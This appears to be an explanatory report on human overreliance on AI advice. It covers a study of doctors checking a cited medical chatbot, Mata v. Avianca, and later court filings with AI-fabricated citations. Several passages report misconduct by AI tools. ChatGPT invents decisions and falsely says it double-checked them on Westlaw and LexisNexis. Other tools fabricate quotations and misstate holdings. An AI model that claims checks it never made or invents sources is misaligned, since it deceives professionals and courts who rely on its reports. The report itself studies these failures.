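One model planned the search, sometimes splitting the question into two or three narrower ones, and retrieved the 50 passages that matched best. It then checked whether they contained enough information. If not, it rewrote the query to fill the gap and searched again, for up to three rounds in total. A ranking program passed the ten best passages to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which was instructed to answer only from those passages and list the ones it had used.

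In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with a chatbot that displayed its source passages. They rated the ease of verifying sources at 84% for the second chatbot and 35% for ChatGPT. The study measured the doctors' opinions of the answers, not whether the sources helped them reject wrong ones.

### What the doctors did

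Chanda and colleagues recruited licensed doctors who assess skin conditions in their work. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, following the same steps every time:

1. The doctor read the question and chose an answer without help.
2. The doctor saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and marked each passage as supporting the answer or not.
3. The doctor kept or changed the original answer.

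The researchers left out questions for which CORA cited more than five passages, to limit the reading. They highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so that doctors would judge the text rather than its publisher's reputation. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and doctors never learned whether an answer was right. The session was expected to last 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

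### Answers before and after the advice

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The doctors were right 521 times out of 736 (70.8%) before seeing the advice and 608 times (82.6%) afterwards. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

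*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) used the same before-and-after design and found a similar balance of benefit and harm. Primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 patient scenarios and revised them after reading an AI recommendation. The revisions brought 25.5% of plans closer to medical guidelines and took 3.0% further away. Chanda's doctors made 3.1% of their answers worse. These low figures are reassuring about the overall effect, but they are weak evidence of how doctors handle wrong advice, because most of the advice was right.

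RAIR and RSR, the measures of how well people accept right advice and resist wrong advice, separate the two situations:

RAIR = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

RSR = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

The doctors therefore rejected about a third of the correct advice that could have corrected their mistakes, and abandoned about a third of their correct answers that CORA contradicted.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
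|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Doctors changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and CORA was wrong in 17 of those cases. In the other six, shown in the first row, CORA agreed with the doctor's right answer and the doctor still changed it. Chanda and colleagues don't explain these six cases. Some doctors may have clicked the wrong option, or a cited passage may have made them doubt their answer.

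CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, an average of two per doctor. As a safeguard against these errors, doctors failed in 61 of the 92 cases (66%) and reached the right answer in the other 31. Most of the failures came from the last row, where the doctor did not know the answer either. By the narrower way of counting overreliance, doctors gave in to 17 of 48 wrong answers (35%).

CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better on average by copying its answer every time. They achieved about 71% of the available gain, a larger share than in most of the earlier vignette trials.

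### How citations affected the doctors' decisions

Chanda and colleagues then split RAIR and RSR by whether the doctor thought the citations supported CORA's answer. They report percentages, from which readers can work out the counts.

| | Doctor saw support | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
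| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When doctors thought the citations didn't support CORA's advice, they were very good at resisting wrong advice, but they also rejected two-thirds of the right advice. When they found the citations convincing, they abandoned their own answer in 77% of cases where CORA was right. They did so not much less often when CORA was wrong, giving up 15 of 23 right answers (65%).

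Apparent support from the citations was only a weak sign that CORA was right. In the 219 decisions where either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both, CORA was right 84% of the time when the doctor saw support and 67% of the time when the doctor saw none. A doctor who switched only when the citations seemed supportive would have scored about 84% overall, compared with 87.5% for copying CORA every time. Following this rule would have prevented 25 harmful changes but also 50 helpful ones.

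In Chanda and colleagues' interpretation, the doctors responded to the evidence and did not simply defer to the chatbot, but their sense of how well a passage supported an answer did not match how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers call this problem "grounding miscalibration".

They suggest that a passage can be on the right topic without containing the fact that settles the question. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat acne in a pregnant woman. The chatbot recommends doxycycline and cites a genuine guideline that recommends the drug for acne in adults. But the cited passage does not mention pregnancy, when doctors generally avoid doxycycline. A doctor who checks only whether the passage recommends the drug will find that it does.

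Judging whether a passage supports an answer also seems to be difficult in itself. The doctors in Chanda's study often disagreed with one another about it. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a study of doctors' reactions to answers about complex medical problems, found that the doctors' satisfaction did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality.

### Whether the citations caused the overreliance

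Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the link between perceived support and switching may have other causes. Doctors who were unsure might have been more easily persuaded by both the passage and the chatbot. Doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have accepted the answer first and then read the passages as supporting it. They may also have felt it would be inconsistent not to switch after marking a passage as supportive.

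The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show whether the citations made doctors more or less likely to resist wrong answers. No group reconsidered the questions without CORA, either alone or with an ordinary search tool, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from a second look.

An experiment that randomly assigned whether answers came with sources found that sources reduced overreliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults difficult factual questions and gave them a chatbot's answers. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, people agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it had no sources and 68.2% if it had three. Sources also raised agreement with right answers, from 67.2% to 73.4%.

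The studies may have differed because of what their sources contained. Kim and colleagues prompted the chatbot to defend wrong answers, but the sources they showed were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Someone who opened one could often find the right answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the chatbot because its sources contradicted it. CORA, however, made its own mistakes while working from the passages it cited. A passage that led the model to a wrong answer could easily mislead a doctor in the same way.

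Citations can also raise trust without being relevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations. When the citations were chosen at random, the increase was about a third as large. The study measured trust, not reliance, and its participants were not doctors.

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the possible causes. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, match only its topic or contradict it, and would show some answers with no passage.

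### How much the 48 cases can show

The results on wrong advice come from 48 decisions, and the doctor found the citations supportive in only 23 of them. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall RSR of 64.6% is about 50% to 77%. For decisions where the doctor found the citations supportive, the RSR was 34.8%, with an interval of about 19% to 55%. For the rest, it was 92%, with an interval of about 75% to 98%. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because the same doctors made several decisions.

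The gap between 34.8% and 92% is still unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.001). The small sample makes the size of the gap uncertain, but it is not a strong reason to doubt that the gap exists.

The study may also have treated some of CORA's correct answers as wrong. Chanda and colleagues took nearly all their questions from MedMCQA and MedQA, two public collections of medical exam questions. A doctor who reviewed samples of both for *Medmarks* (2026) found defective questions, including one that referred to a missing summary. *From Small to Large* (2026) used an AI model to audit the official answers to 94 other medical questions. All twelve models tested had missed these questions, and at least eight had chosen the same answer. For 59 of the questions, both the auditing model and a second AI reviewer rejected the official answer or found it doubtful. No doctor had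 yet confirmed the audit, and the share of faulty official answers should be far lower among ordinary questions because these 94 were unusually suspicious.

Chanda and colleagues used a model to check for defects such as missing options, but this would not catch an outdated answer key. If a guideline had changed since the exam, CORA might cite the new advice correctly, and a doctor who followed it would be counted as having given up a right answer. If five of the 17 cases were of this kind, excluding them would raise RSR from 65% to 72%. Such cases would also make the citations look more misleading than they were, because the cited passages would support CORA's answer.

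### How the study differs from ordinary practice

Multiple-choice questions give the doctor a short list that contains the right answer, whereas in a clinic the doctor has to think of the possible answers. The researchers chose Llama 4 Scout because a hospital could run it on its own computers and keep patient data there, not because it was the most capable model available. A newer model would probably be wrong less often.

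The study also required doctors to commit to an answer first and to judge every cited passage. These steps should help them notice a mistake, but many doctors would skip them at work. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether models can support medical claims with exact quotations, notes that professionals may not have time to check an answer against its sources. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

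Doctors report similar habits with OpenEvidence, a chatbot that cites medical literature. About 65% of US doctors used it in a single month, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. The article also cites NBC News interviews in which most doctors said they open the sources only when a result surprises them. A doctor with this habit would check when the chatbot contradicts a firm opinion, as in the 48 decisive cases here. But a doctor who asks the chatbot before forming an opinion may not find a wrong answer surprising.

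Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 of the chatbot's citations and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the chatbot's claims. References that don't support the claims are a separate problem, which also affects legal research tools. Chanda's doctors saw genuine passages with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still judged that those passages supported CORA's wrong answer in 23 of the 48 cases where they had already chosen the right one.

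## Mata v. Avianca and the first widely known fabricated citations

In March 2023, a New York law firm filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research and another signed the brief, and neither had read the decisions in full. Opposing lawyers and the judge could not find the decisions, but the firm took ten more weeks to admit where they came from.

Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, questioned both lawyers under oath and had a copy of the ChatGPT history of the lawyer who did the research. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel (2023) used this evidence to trace how each check failed, in far more detail than most court records of AI errors contain.

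### The claim and the deadline

Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued the airline in July 2020, but it had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, and US law automatically pauses lawsuits against a bankrupt company. After Avianca emerged from bankruptcy, he dropped the first suit and filed a new one on 2 February 2022.

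The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, so Mata's deadline passed in August 2021. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the new suit, which had been filed about five months late. Mata's lawyers replied that New York's three-year limit applied instead, or that the bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, the treaty's deadline.

### The research and the brief

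Steven Schwartz had practised for about 30 years at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, always in state courts. He could not practise in the federal court where Avianca had moved the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record while Schwartz continued to do the work.

Schwartz had little access to federal decisions through Fastcase, his firm's legal database, and the firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main commercial databases. He tried ChatGPT, which he had never used for work. In a sworn statement excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he said he had thought it was "a highly sophisticated search engine".

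Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy" under the treaty. He then asked for supporting case law, specific rulings and more cases. None of the requests Castel quotes asked whether a court had rejected the argument. A court had rejected it in Ireland v. AMR Corp. in 2014, but the brief does not mention that case. Schwartz's research therefore led him to cite cases that did not exist (an error of commission) and to miss a real one that went against his client (an error of omission).

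The brief, LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), relies most heavily on "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" and quotes from it at length. The citation refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts, but that page belongs to an unrelated case.

According to Castel's opinion, ChatGPT invented six of the decisions that the lawyers cited and later submitted to the court: Varghese, Miller, Petersen, Shaboon, Martinez and Durden. The brief also cited a seventh, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, which does not exist as cited, although the Supreme Court decided a different case with that name in 1996. The usual count is six because the lawyers never produced a copy of the seventh decision.

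Castel found that most of the real decisions in the brief did not support the points for which the lawyers cited them. Discovering this required reading the decisions, not just confirming that each case existed.

### The researching lawyer

Schwartz had the first chance to catch the error. He asked ChatGPT for the full decisions, but each time it returned only text labeled a "brief excerpt". He also knew of free websites where he could look up decisions by citation. He searched for Varghese and could not find it. His testimony does not make clear whether he searched before filing the brief in March or before submitting the supposed decisions in April.

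His check had therefore given the right result, but he still believed ChatGPT. When Avianca's lawyers reported they couldn't find the cases either, he told himself, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." The first guess was especially weak, because a citation to the Federal Reporter means the decision has been published.

This resembles the experiments cited by Lyell and colleagues, in which people followed bad advice after opening the information that contradicted it. But Schwartz faced punishment when he described his thinking, so he had a reason to present his mistake as sincere. Castel disbelieved some of his testimony, including his claim that he thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department".

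### The lawyer who signed

LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. He testified that he had checked it for "flow" and large grammatical errors. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and did not read any of the cases. There is no evidence that he asked Schwartz about the research, although he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court.

Schwartz (2023), in *Affidavit*, swore that LoDuca did not know how Schwartz had done the research. If so, LoDuca thought he was relying on a person, and he was not showing automation bias. His signature made it look as if two lawyers had checked the citations, but neither had. A firm that requires a second lawyer to approve AI-assisted work could have the same problem if that lawyer reviews only the writing.

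### The opponent and the judge

On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca forwarded their filing to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but did not withdraw the brief or tell LoDuca about the problem.

Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find several of them. On 11 April he ordered LoDuca to submit copies of eight decisions or have the lawsuit dismissed, and the next day he added Zicherman to the list. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one on vacation, and LoDuca later admitted that he had known this.

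Schwartz found two of the decisions on Fastcase. He went back to ChatGPT for copies of the other six, and it generated partial texts. He attached them to an affidavit, which LoDuca looked over and signed on 25 April. LoDuca (2023), in *Response in Opposition to Motion*, warned that the texts might be "only what is made available by online database" but did not name the database. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that five of the exhibits were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, with one of its buttons still visible (Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*).

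A careful reader could have spotted the fabrications without any database. The Varghese opinion starts with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then switches to a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The Petersen opinion confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as a precedent.

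The citations and docket numbers (the numbers courts use to file cases) were also easy to check. Castel compared three of the invented decisions with the real records:

| Invented decision | Real case at that citation | Real case with that docket number |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | J.D. v. Azar | Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General |
| Miller v. United Airlines | Greenleaf v. Garlock | Vitale v. First Fidelity |
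| Petersen v. Iran Air | United States v. ISS Marine Services | Cummins-Allison Corp. v. Kappos |

Avianca's lawyers did similar searches and told the court on 26 April that they doubted the cases were authentic. Castel also checked with the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided Varghese. The clerk replied that the court had had no party by that name since at least 2010. Castel (2023) reported this on 4 May in *Order to Show Cause*, which required LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. On 25 May, Schwartz admitted that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

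Avianca's lawyers and the judge caught the error because they checked records that did not depend on ChatGPT, and when they could not find a case, they suspected it might not exist.

### Asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it answered yes. When he asked for its source, it replied that it had double-checked and that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It gave a similar assurance about the other cases.

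Steven Schwartz gave inconsistent accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. His May affidavit implied that its answers had misled him before he submitted the cases. In June he said that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected that ChatGPT was unreliable, and that its answers confirmed this. If the June account is correct, the false assurances did not cause either filing.

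In any case, ChatGPT's answers were not an independent check because, as Willison explains, it had not double-checked anything. It produced a likely continuation of the conversation, and people who are asked whether they are sure often say they have checked. If the question comes in the same conversation as the invented case, the model also uses that earlier text to write its answer, which makes a reply consistent with it more likely.

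A "yes" is useful evidence only if the system says it much less often about invented cases than about real ones. Suppose a chatbot says "yes" for 95% of real cases and 90% of those it has invented, and a lawyer thinks a case is equally likely to be real or invented. After a "yes", the chance that it is real is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

The lawyer has learned almost nothing. By contrast, suppose the lawyer searches a database that contains 99% of real decisions and no invented ones. If the case isn't there, the chance that it is real falls from 50% to about 1%.

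When Willison asked ChatGPT to summarise Varghese in May 2023, it sometimes invented a summary and sometimes replied that it could find no information. Asking repeatedly might have exposed the problem, but someone who gets a confident "yes" the first time has little reason to ask again. Many newer chatbots can search the web, which can help a lawyer find the actual decision, but the lawyer still has to read it.

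### What the court punished

Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, and compared it with getting help from junior lawyers or databases. He did not punish the lawyers for using AI, but wrote that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

That duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts. A lawyer who files a document certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who later learns that an argument has no merit may not keep advancing it.

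Fortune (2023) reported that the firm's lawyer told Judge Castel the filing "resulted from carelessness, not bad faith". The distinction mattered because Castel had started the sanctions proceedings himself, and precedent in that court requires bad faith when a judge acts without a request from the opposing party. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the brief, and after that unreasonable conduct could have been enough for sanctions.

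Castel found that both lawyers acted in bad faith. LoDuca signed the March brief without making any inquiry, swore to the April affidavit with no basis for it, and lied about his vacation. Schwartz failed to tell the court in April that he couldn't find Varghese. Castel concluded that Schwartz knew the case very probably did not exist and deliberately avoided confirming it. Schwartz also claimed that ChatGPT "supplemented" his research, when it was the only source of his substantive arguments.

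Schwartz's poor research alone would not have met this standard. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca or the court questioned the cases.

The March brief is clear evidence of overreliance, since Castel did not find that Schwartz knew at the time that the cases were invented. The April affidavit is less clear evidence, because by then Schwartz had strong reasons to doubt the cases and may have been protecting himself.

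Castel imposed a joint $5,000 fine on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to send his opinion to Mata and to each real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. He did not require an apology, but the lawyers sent apologies anyway, according to Law360's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023). In choosing the penalty, he considered their remorse and clean records, the publicity, and the training the firm had already arranged.

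On the same day, Castel dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late, following the reasoning in *Ireland v. AMR Corp.* (Castel, 2023, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*). Mata would therefore probably have lost even if his lawyers had cited only real cases, but Avianca's lawyers and the court still spent time on the invented ones.

### Why the case gives no error rate

The case shows that a formal duty to check can fail to prevent a mistake even when several people have a chance to catch it. Court records like those in this case cannot establish how often this happens.

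Two unverified reports that Willison collected in May 2023 describe the kind of incident that is missing from the public record. A law professor wrote that he had just talked to a partner at a large firm who had received memos with invented citations from at least two junior lawyers. Another lawyer wrote that in the past week two colleagues' opponents had filed briefs citing invented cases, and that one judge did not care.

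The circumstances were also unusual, because Schwartz was working in an unfamiliar field, without a suitable database, and using ChatGPT professionally for the first time. A specialist with a Westlaw account might have found the error in minutes. But Avianca's lawyers looked up the citations, and an opponent without a lawyer might not have noticed they were fabricated.

Courts have since identified many more filings with fabricated citations. To estimate a rate, however, researchers would need to check a random sample of filings and find out which lawyers had used AI to prepare them.

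## Fabricated citations in court since 2023

By November 2026, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin had collected 2,334 court decisions about false material generated by AI, most often fabricated citations. *Mata v. Avianca* is one of the earliest. In the United States, lawyers account for about two-fifths of these decisions, and people representing themselves for nearly all the rest.

The collection shows that lawyers have kept citing invented cases despite fines and bad publicity. Like other court records, it cannot show how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake. Individual decisions are a better source on how lawyers check AI output, because judges often make the lawyer explain what went wrong.

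### What the database contains

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when he realised how little data existed on invented material in court (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on content that AI had invented. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he includes some decisions in which the court discussed alleged AI use without confirming it. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

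The database grew from 116 decisions on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) to 690 by 16 December (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*). Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that month that about five new cases were appearing each day. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells US legal data, gives a total of 2,184 for 10 October.

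Vaquill also downloaded the database and sorted its 1,492 US entries by who had used the AI. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the others involved experts, judges or prosecutors. All but one of the lawyers' entries had a date:

| Year | US decisions involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

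Lawyers make up a smaller share of recorded incidents in Britain. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of UK incidents, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% as involving people without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers or their firms, and the rest as mixed or unclear. His list includes suspected and disputed incidents, and he warns that the percentages do not show which group makes more errors.

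Only the cases in which lawyers filed fabricated citations are direct evidence of whether professionals check AI advice. People who represent themselves may not have access to a legal database and may not know that a chatbot can invent a court decision.

### Why the count is not an error rate

To find out how often lawyers who use AI file invented material, researchers would need to calculate this fraction:

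Error rate = AI-assisted filings that contain invented material ÷ all AI-assisted filings

The database gives neither number. It includes an invented case only if someone notices the problem, a judge discusses the problem in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision.

Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year and 1% contain an invented case. If someone notices half of those, judges mention half of the noticed ones in decisions, and Charlotin finds 80% of the decisions, he will add 200 entries to his database. If judges and opponents become more suspicious and notice 80% of the invented cases, he will add 320, although lawyers are no more careless than before. If AI use doubles while the error rate falls by half, and people still notice only half of the invented cases, he will add 200.

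Even for cases that courts have written about, the total varies by database. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US decisions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The legal database Lexis had warnings about suspect citations on 889 decisions, and Westlaw had them on 797. The relative gap was widest for state courts, with about 340 decisions in Charlotin's database, 216 on Lexis and 152 on Westlaw.

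The number of AI-assisted filings is even harder to establish. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an analysis of complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from four state courts. In Santa Clara, researchers found almost no signs of AI drafting in complaints from 2022, but by 2026 they found them in over a third of the complaints they examined. However, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

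The Stanford researchers calibrated their estimates by comparing complaints with filings from Charlotin's database and filings written before ChatGPT. Even a perfect estimate would include people who used AI only to improve their wording, and it would not measure how many filings contained an invented case.

Some of the growth is probably real. *eDiscovery Today* asks why people have not also found many more cases from 2023 and 2024 if they have simply become better at identifying them. Decisions from those years can still be searched, yet Charlotin had found only 18 in the United States that involved lawyers. However, judges then may have treated a cited case they could not find as an ordinary mistake and not mentioned AI.

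### The fall in 2026

The number of new cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth as of late November.

The fall may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. If he assigns cases to quarters by the date of the decision, 2,217 of the 2,334 cases in the database in November were decided before October. But the database held only 2,184 cases on 10 October, so he must have added at least 33 older decisions in the following six weeks. The third-quarter total could therefore still rise, and the incomplete fourth-quarter figure is especially uncertain.

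Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. An analysis reported by Nature gives this explanation some support. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, researchers took prompts that had exposed odd behaviour in older models and gave them to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. But the analysis had not been peer reviewed, and it covered academic references rather than court citations.

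Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may write about the problem less now that it is familiar. The errors may be changing too. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports the same fall and a legal scholar's warning that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond invented material. If newer tools cite real cases but misdescribe them, fewer people will notice, and the count will fall faster than the number of errors.

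Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right that invented citations are rare, but his database can only give a minimum number of cases.

### Which lawyers appear in the database

Most of the lawyers in these cases work alone or in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a court or an opponent suspected or showed that AI had caused errors in a lawyer's filing. She looked up the size of each firm and sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone.

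Of the 129 firms and government offices, 65 (50%) were lawyers practising alone and 51 (40%) were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 firms were larger. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The remaining cases, such as bankruptcies, fit neither category.

Pfefferkorn describes the legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of the list even if every lawyer were equally likely to make the mistake. These figures therefore do not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Comparing error rates would require the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size. Small firms could still have a higher rate, because they often lack staff to check citations and, like Schwartz's firm, may not pay for a full legal database.

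The data on which AI tools were used have the same weakness. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases include the name of a tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill's newer count, 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers include one. About 57 list ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 list products made for lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often because lawyers use it most.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Charlotin's data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable. That may be true, but testing it would require knowing how often lawyers use each tool.

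Pfefferkorn found five lawyers whom courts had faulted in more than one case, including one faulted in four cases within 30 days. Being caught once does not always make a lawyer more careful, though some of these lawyers may have filed several faulty documents before a court noticed the first.

### United States v. Farris

A 2026 appeal in Kentucky shows how a lawyer can misstate the law with AI while citing only real sources. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a federal case and was challenging an increase in his sentence for his leadership role in drug trafficking. His lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years and represented him at public expense.

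The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) recounts that Howe had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company that owns Westlaw. CoCounsel wrote a first draft of the brief, and Howe spent six hours adding to it. He used the same process for a second brief.

The judges first suspected AI because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then checked the brief's sources and found three quotations that did not exist. Howe had also misdescribed both of the court decisions that he quoted:

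| Source | Claim in the brief | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed a similar increase in sentence | The court upheld the increase |
| *United States v. Anthony* | The court removed an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone | The court removed it over a counting method irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant had admitted directing others |
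| Commentary on the sentencing guidelines | A quoted sentence about "mere presence" | The commentary contains no such sentence |

Howe would have found both decisions if he had searched for them by name. To discover the errors, he had to open each decision, look for the quotation and read what the court had decided. The description of *Washington* was the opposite of the truth, so even a quick reading of the outcome would have exposed the error.

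Howe admitted he had not adequately reviewed the AI draft and said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. His case is clearer evidence of overreliance than the later filings in *Mata*, because he admitted the problem as soon as the court asked and the judges did not accuse him of lying. It also shows that time spent on a draft is a poor measure of how well it was checked, since Howe worked on this one for six hours without properly verifying its sources.

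The judges refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. They also ordered a new lawyer to file new briefs, which delayed Farris's appeal. They wrote that lawyers must understand the risks of AI tools, even tools from a trusted legal technology company.

### A check that worked and an error that survived

In another 2026 case, a lawyer used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a motion in a personal injury lawsuit in Louisiana, *The Straits Times* reports. His law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it, but it was also faulty.

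Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. The lawyer said he had believed Claude's output was accurate.

The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer more suspicious, but he treated it as a list of faults for Claude to fix. He needed someone to check the corrected version against the original decisions, as the clerk had done with the first draft.

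### Errors by large firms, prosecutors and courts

Large firms make these mistakes too. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 over invented citations. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, describes about three dozen errors, including fake passages attributed to real cases. The firm said some of the errors were clerical. It can afford legal databases and people to check citations, so its errors are harder to blame on a lack of resources.

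Blaze News also describes an error by Latham & Watkins, the firm defending Anthropic in a copyright lawsuit. A lawyer there reportedly used Claude to produce an academic journal citation, which had an invented title and authors.

Lawyers may also rely on AI without deciding to consult a chatbot. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, which says the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's own explanation "unsatisfactory".

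Judges have made the same mistake. Charlotin's table includes an entry from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, dated January 2026, that lists a judge as the AI user and four fabricated decisions, without further details. Lawyers normally trust a judge's citations more than an opponent's, so they may be less likely to check them.

A court can spread a fabricated case by exposing it. When Castel punished the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first added the full text to their databases and linked the citations inside it. For a few days, a lawyer searching either database for a phrase from *Varghese* could have found the decision.

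Both companies soon replaced the text with an image and added warnings. They now put notices on decisions that discuss suspect citations and try not to link those citations. They have sometimes linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation, which could make the fake look genuine to someone who did not open the link.

### Penalties and what lawyers do after being caught

Many entries record no serious punishment. By Vaquill's count, 116 (20%) of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Payments of more than a dollar, which include fines and opponents' legal fees, appear in 158 entries (27%). The median of these payments was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

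Courts often base the penalty partly on how the lawyer responds. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) found that a lawyer had used AI to write much or all of a reply brief without verifying it, and was not forthcoming when the court questioned her. Vaquill reports that the judges ordered her to pay $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. In *Couvrette*, the court called it a cover-up to delete the fake cases but keep the legal claims they had supported.

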